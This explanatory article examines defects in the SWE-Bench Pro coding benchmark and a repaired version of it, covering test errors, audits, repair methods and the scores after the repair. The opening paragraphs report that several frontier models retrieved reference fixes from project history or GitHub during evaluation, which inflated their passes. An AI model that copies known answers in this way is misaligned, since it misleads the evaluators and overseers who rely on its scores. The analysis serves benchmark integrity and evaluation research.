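Models could retrieve the fix because the original setup included each project's later history with the code and often allowed internet access. According to VentureBeat, the company Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had each retrieved the fix in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed. Those attempts accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never retrieved the fix, and the Gemini models did so in about 1% of attempts, so this behavior also distorted the comparison between companies.

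In tests by Dan and colleagues, an unnamed frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub in 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them. The 114 lost passes equal 15.6% of the benchmark, more than the 10% that OpenAI's estimate implies must have been passes on broken tasks. The model still passed about two thirds of these 351 tasks without copying, so a copied solution does not show that a task was beyond its ability.

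A copied fix usually works, so passing it can be the correct judgement of the code, and neither problem accuracy nor verdict accuracy counts the pass as an error. To prevent or detect copying, evaluators have to block access to the solution or inspect how the model produced its answer. Epoch AI blocks access on SWE-bench Verified by running models without a network connection and removing all project history after the original bug report.

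### Datacurve's audit

Another part of Datacurve's audit found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests gave wrong results on about a third of the attempts reviewed. According to VentureBeat, the tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

The 8.5% and 24% figures are more likely to be shares of all attempts than error rates. If they were error rates, the overall share of wrong verdicts would be their average, weighted by the numbers of wrong and correct solutions, so it could not exceed 24%. The reported share is a third, which matches the sum of the two figures, 32.5%. Datacurve's site gives the result as "8% false positives and 25% false negatives", which also adds up to about a third, although it does not say what the percentages are shares of.

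The actual error rates would then be considerably higher. Suppose half of the attempts passed. Correct solutions that passed would make up 41.5% of all attempts, and correct solutions that failed would make up another 24%, for a total of 65.5%. The tests would therefore reject 24/65.5, or about 37%, of correct solutions and accept 8.5/34.5, or about 25%, of wrong ones. The second rate is close to the 23.5% from TestJack's audit of the same benchmark.

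The model in the earlier example, which is right 80% of the time, would then score about 56%, instead of the 62% obtained by treating Datacurve's figures as error rates.

The language model that judged the solutions may have missed some subtle mistakes. It found almost no errors in DeepSWE's tests, with error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%, but TestJack rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE solutions. Anthropic also reports that DeepSWE's tests failed some valid solutions by its model Fable 5.1, though it has an interest in explaining that model's failures.

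An independent audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks, done with Claude's help, often found lenient tests, and task descriptions with far more detail than the tests required. The extra detail makes a task easier because it reveals how the original developers approached it.

### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, published a repaired version in October 2026. They kept 642 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. They repaired 391 of the tasks they kept, and the other 251 received only changes to the grading system that applied to every task.

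The team first repaired 40 of the software environments in which models work. Engineers then revised 387 tasks that an automated audit had flagged. In the third round, two audits together flagged 200 tasks, one by comparing the descriptions with the tests and reference solutions and the other by examining failed attempts. Twenty-three engineers checked these flags, and a final review of the whole set led to changes in 340 other tasks.

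If a test checked behaviour that the description omitted, the engineers added the behaviour to the description without saying how to implement it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the revised description. The team kept the revision only if this solution passed the hidden tests. The engineers did not rewrite tests to fit a description, or descriptions to fit a wrong test. They usually discarded a task if its tests were at fault.

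This blind check is good evidence that the description is sufficient, because the engineer could not rely on the reference solution. A model passing the revised task would be weaker evidence, since it might remember the original fix. However, the tests may still reject other correct approaches, and one passing solution is no evidence of whether they accept wrong ones.

One repair involved vuls, a security scanner. When the scanner cannot read an application's name, it has to use the name of the application's folder. The task description omitted the rule to remove the `.app` ending, so the models' code returned `Sample.app` when the test required `Sample`. No model had passed the original task in the team's runs, but all five systems the team compared passed after the engineers added the missing rule.

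Other repairs changed only the grading. In one flipt task, every correct solution must edit a configuration file that the hidden tests also edit. The old grading system could not combine the two edits, so it failed correct solutions. Such conflicts caused 44 failed attempts by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, and the new system has none.

### Why 66% is not a fault rate

The team repaired or discarded 480 tasks, 66% of the original benchmark. That is more than twice OpenAI's 30%, but OpenAI counted tasks it considered broken, while the team counted a task as repaired if it changed at least one task-specific file. The table gives the main reason for each repair or removal.

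| Main reason | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description omits | 119 | 22 |
| Description and tests contradict each other | 10 | 5 |
| Tests are insufficient | 1 | 33 |
| Description gives away the tests or solution | 18 | 4 |
| Fault in the grading system or software environment | 228 | 19 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The largest group is mostly made up of 223 tasks in which the team changed only grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of the project's whole collection. Some of these changes prevented crashes and timeouts. Others may never have affected a verdict, and Dan and colleagues do not report how many changes did. The 15 miscellaneous repairs fixed no defects.

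The first three rows match OpenAI's categories most closely. They contain 190 tasks, or 26.0% of the original benchmark, slightly below OpenAI's range of 27.4% to 34.1%. This suggests the two audits broadly agree, although they may have picked out different tasks. Even some of these 190 tasks may have been fair before the repair, because a solver could have inferred a missing detail from the surrounding code.

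The number 200 also appears in both audits, but with different meanings. OpenAI's agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks in the original benchmark to be broken. Dan and colleagues' third round flagged 200 tasks after two rounds of repairs, and 43 of those stayed unchanged.

### Scores after the repair

Dan and colleagues tested 11 systems on the repaired benchmark. Each system combined a model with software that let the model run commands and edit files. The models had no internet access, and the grading system applied their changes to a fresh copy of the project. The table shows seven of the systems, with a separate column for 51 tasks the team selected as hard.

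| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 79.2% on the original benchmark, or about 579 of the 731 tasks. Removing tasks cannot account for the whole increase. Even if Opus 5 had failed all 89 discarded tasks, its score on the other 642 would have been 90.2%. Opus 5 now passes 638 of them, so at least 59 of the extra passes came from the repairs or from differences in how the two companies ran the tests.

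The repairs are probably the main reason. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks with repaired descriptions. Before the repairs, every system had failed 18 of them. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of the repaired tasks. Some tasks may have become easier as well as fairer, because a more explicit description leaves the solver less to work out from the code. But many of the original failures clearly weren't due to limits in the models' programming ability.

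Each of the 642 tasks was passed by at least one system, so the performance ceiling is 100%. Dan and colleagues take this as independent confirmation that every task is solvable. But a pass doesn't show that the solution was correct or that the model worked it out from the description. The original solutions were public before the companies trained these models, and blocking the internet does not remove any that a model memorized in training.

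The repaired benchmark may still accept many wrong solutions. The team identified insufficient tests as the main fault in only 34 of the 731 tasks, and added a check to just one of them. TestJack rejected 29.2% of the passing solutions on the original SWE-Bench Pro, which seems too many for those 34 tasks to explain. Since the hidden tests are otherwise almost unchanged, the repair probably removed many false rejections but fewer false acceptances. Running TestJack on Opus 5's 638 passing solutions would show how many meet all the requirements.

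### Models used in the audit

The team looked for unfair failures in attempts by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, each running in two different sets of software. This could favour those models. The team could find a test that rejected a reasonable choice by Opus 5, but might miss one that rejected a reasonable choice made only by Kimi K3.

This effect cannot explain the largest differences. Of the 200 tasks flagged in the third round, only 39 came solely from examining failures, while Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 differ by about 78 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse than several models the team had not used in this audit, including Kimi K3.

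Small differences in score are less certain. Opus 5 failed four tasks and Kimi K3 failed 16, so Kimi K3 would match Opus 5 if 12 of its failures were unfair. Fable 5.1 failed six, but it comes from the same company as Opus 5 and may make similar choices, and so benefit from the same repairs. The 11 systems had only about 376 failures in total. Examining them all in the same way would remove most of the advantage from these repairs, and a judge model could do much of that work.

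The 51 hard tasks have a different bias. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it, which tends to lower the scores of the models used for the selection. Some tasks probably also qualified because they had faults. The final review edited the descriptions of 39 of them after the selection, which may partly explain why Opus 5 now passes 50 of the 51. The hard tasks still separate some models well. GPT-6 Astra passes 46 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash passes 30, though the two do about equally well on the other 591 tasks.

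### Repair or removal

Removing broken tasks takes less work than repairing them, but the corrected score can't be calculated from the totals alone. If OpenAI removed the 249 tasks that its engineers judged broken, 482 would remain. The model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 of the original tasks. Its corrected score could be anywhere from 70%, if it passed all 249 broken tasks and 338 of the others, to 100%, if it passed all 482 of the others.

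Removing problems also changes what a benchmark measures if some kinds of task are harder to test fairly than others. Repairing them keeps more of the original variety, but a revised description can make a task easier or give away the solution. Dan and colleagues discarded a task when stating what its tests required would have given away the solution.

Dan and colleagues compare their repair with a smaller one by another team, called SWE-Bench Pro Verified. That team refined 102 tasks, starting from public complaints and earlier audits, including OpenAI's. It checked the refinements by running models on them, without the blind human check. Faults that nobody had reported could therefore remain, and a model that remembered the original fix could pass a task whose description was still incomplete.

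SWE-Bench Pro Verified also blocks a list of websites where models could find solutions, while Dan and colleagues allow a connection only to the model itself. When leaked solutions were blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. If the model attempted all 731 tasks, its score fell by about 23 percentage points, more than twice the 10 points of passes that OpenAI's fault estimate implies.
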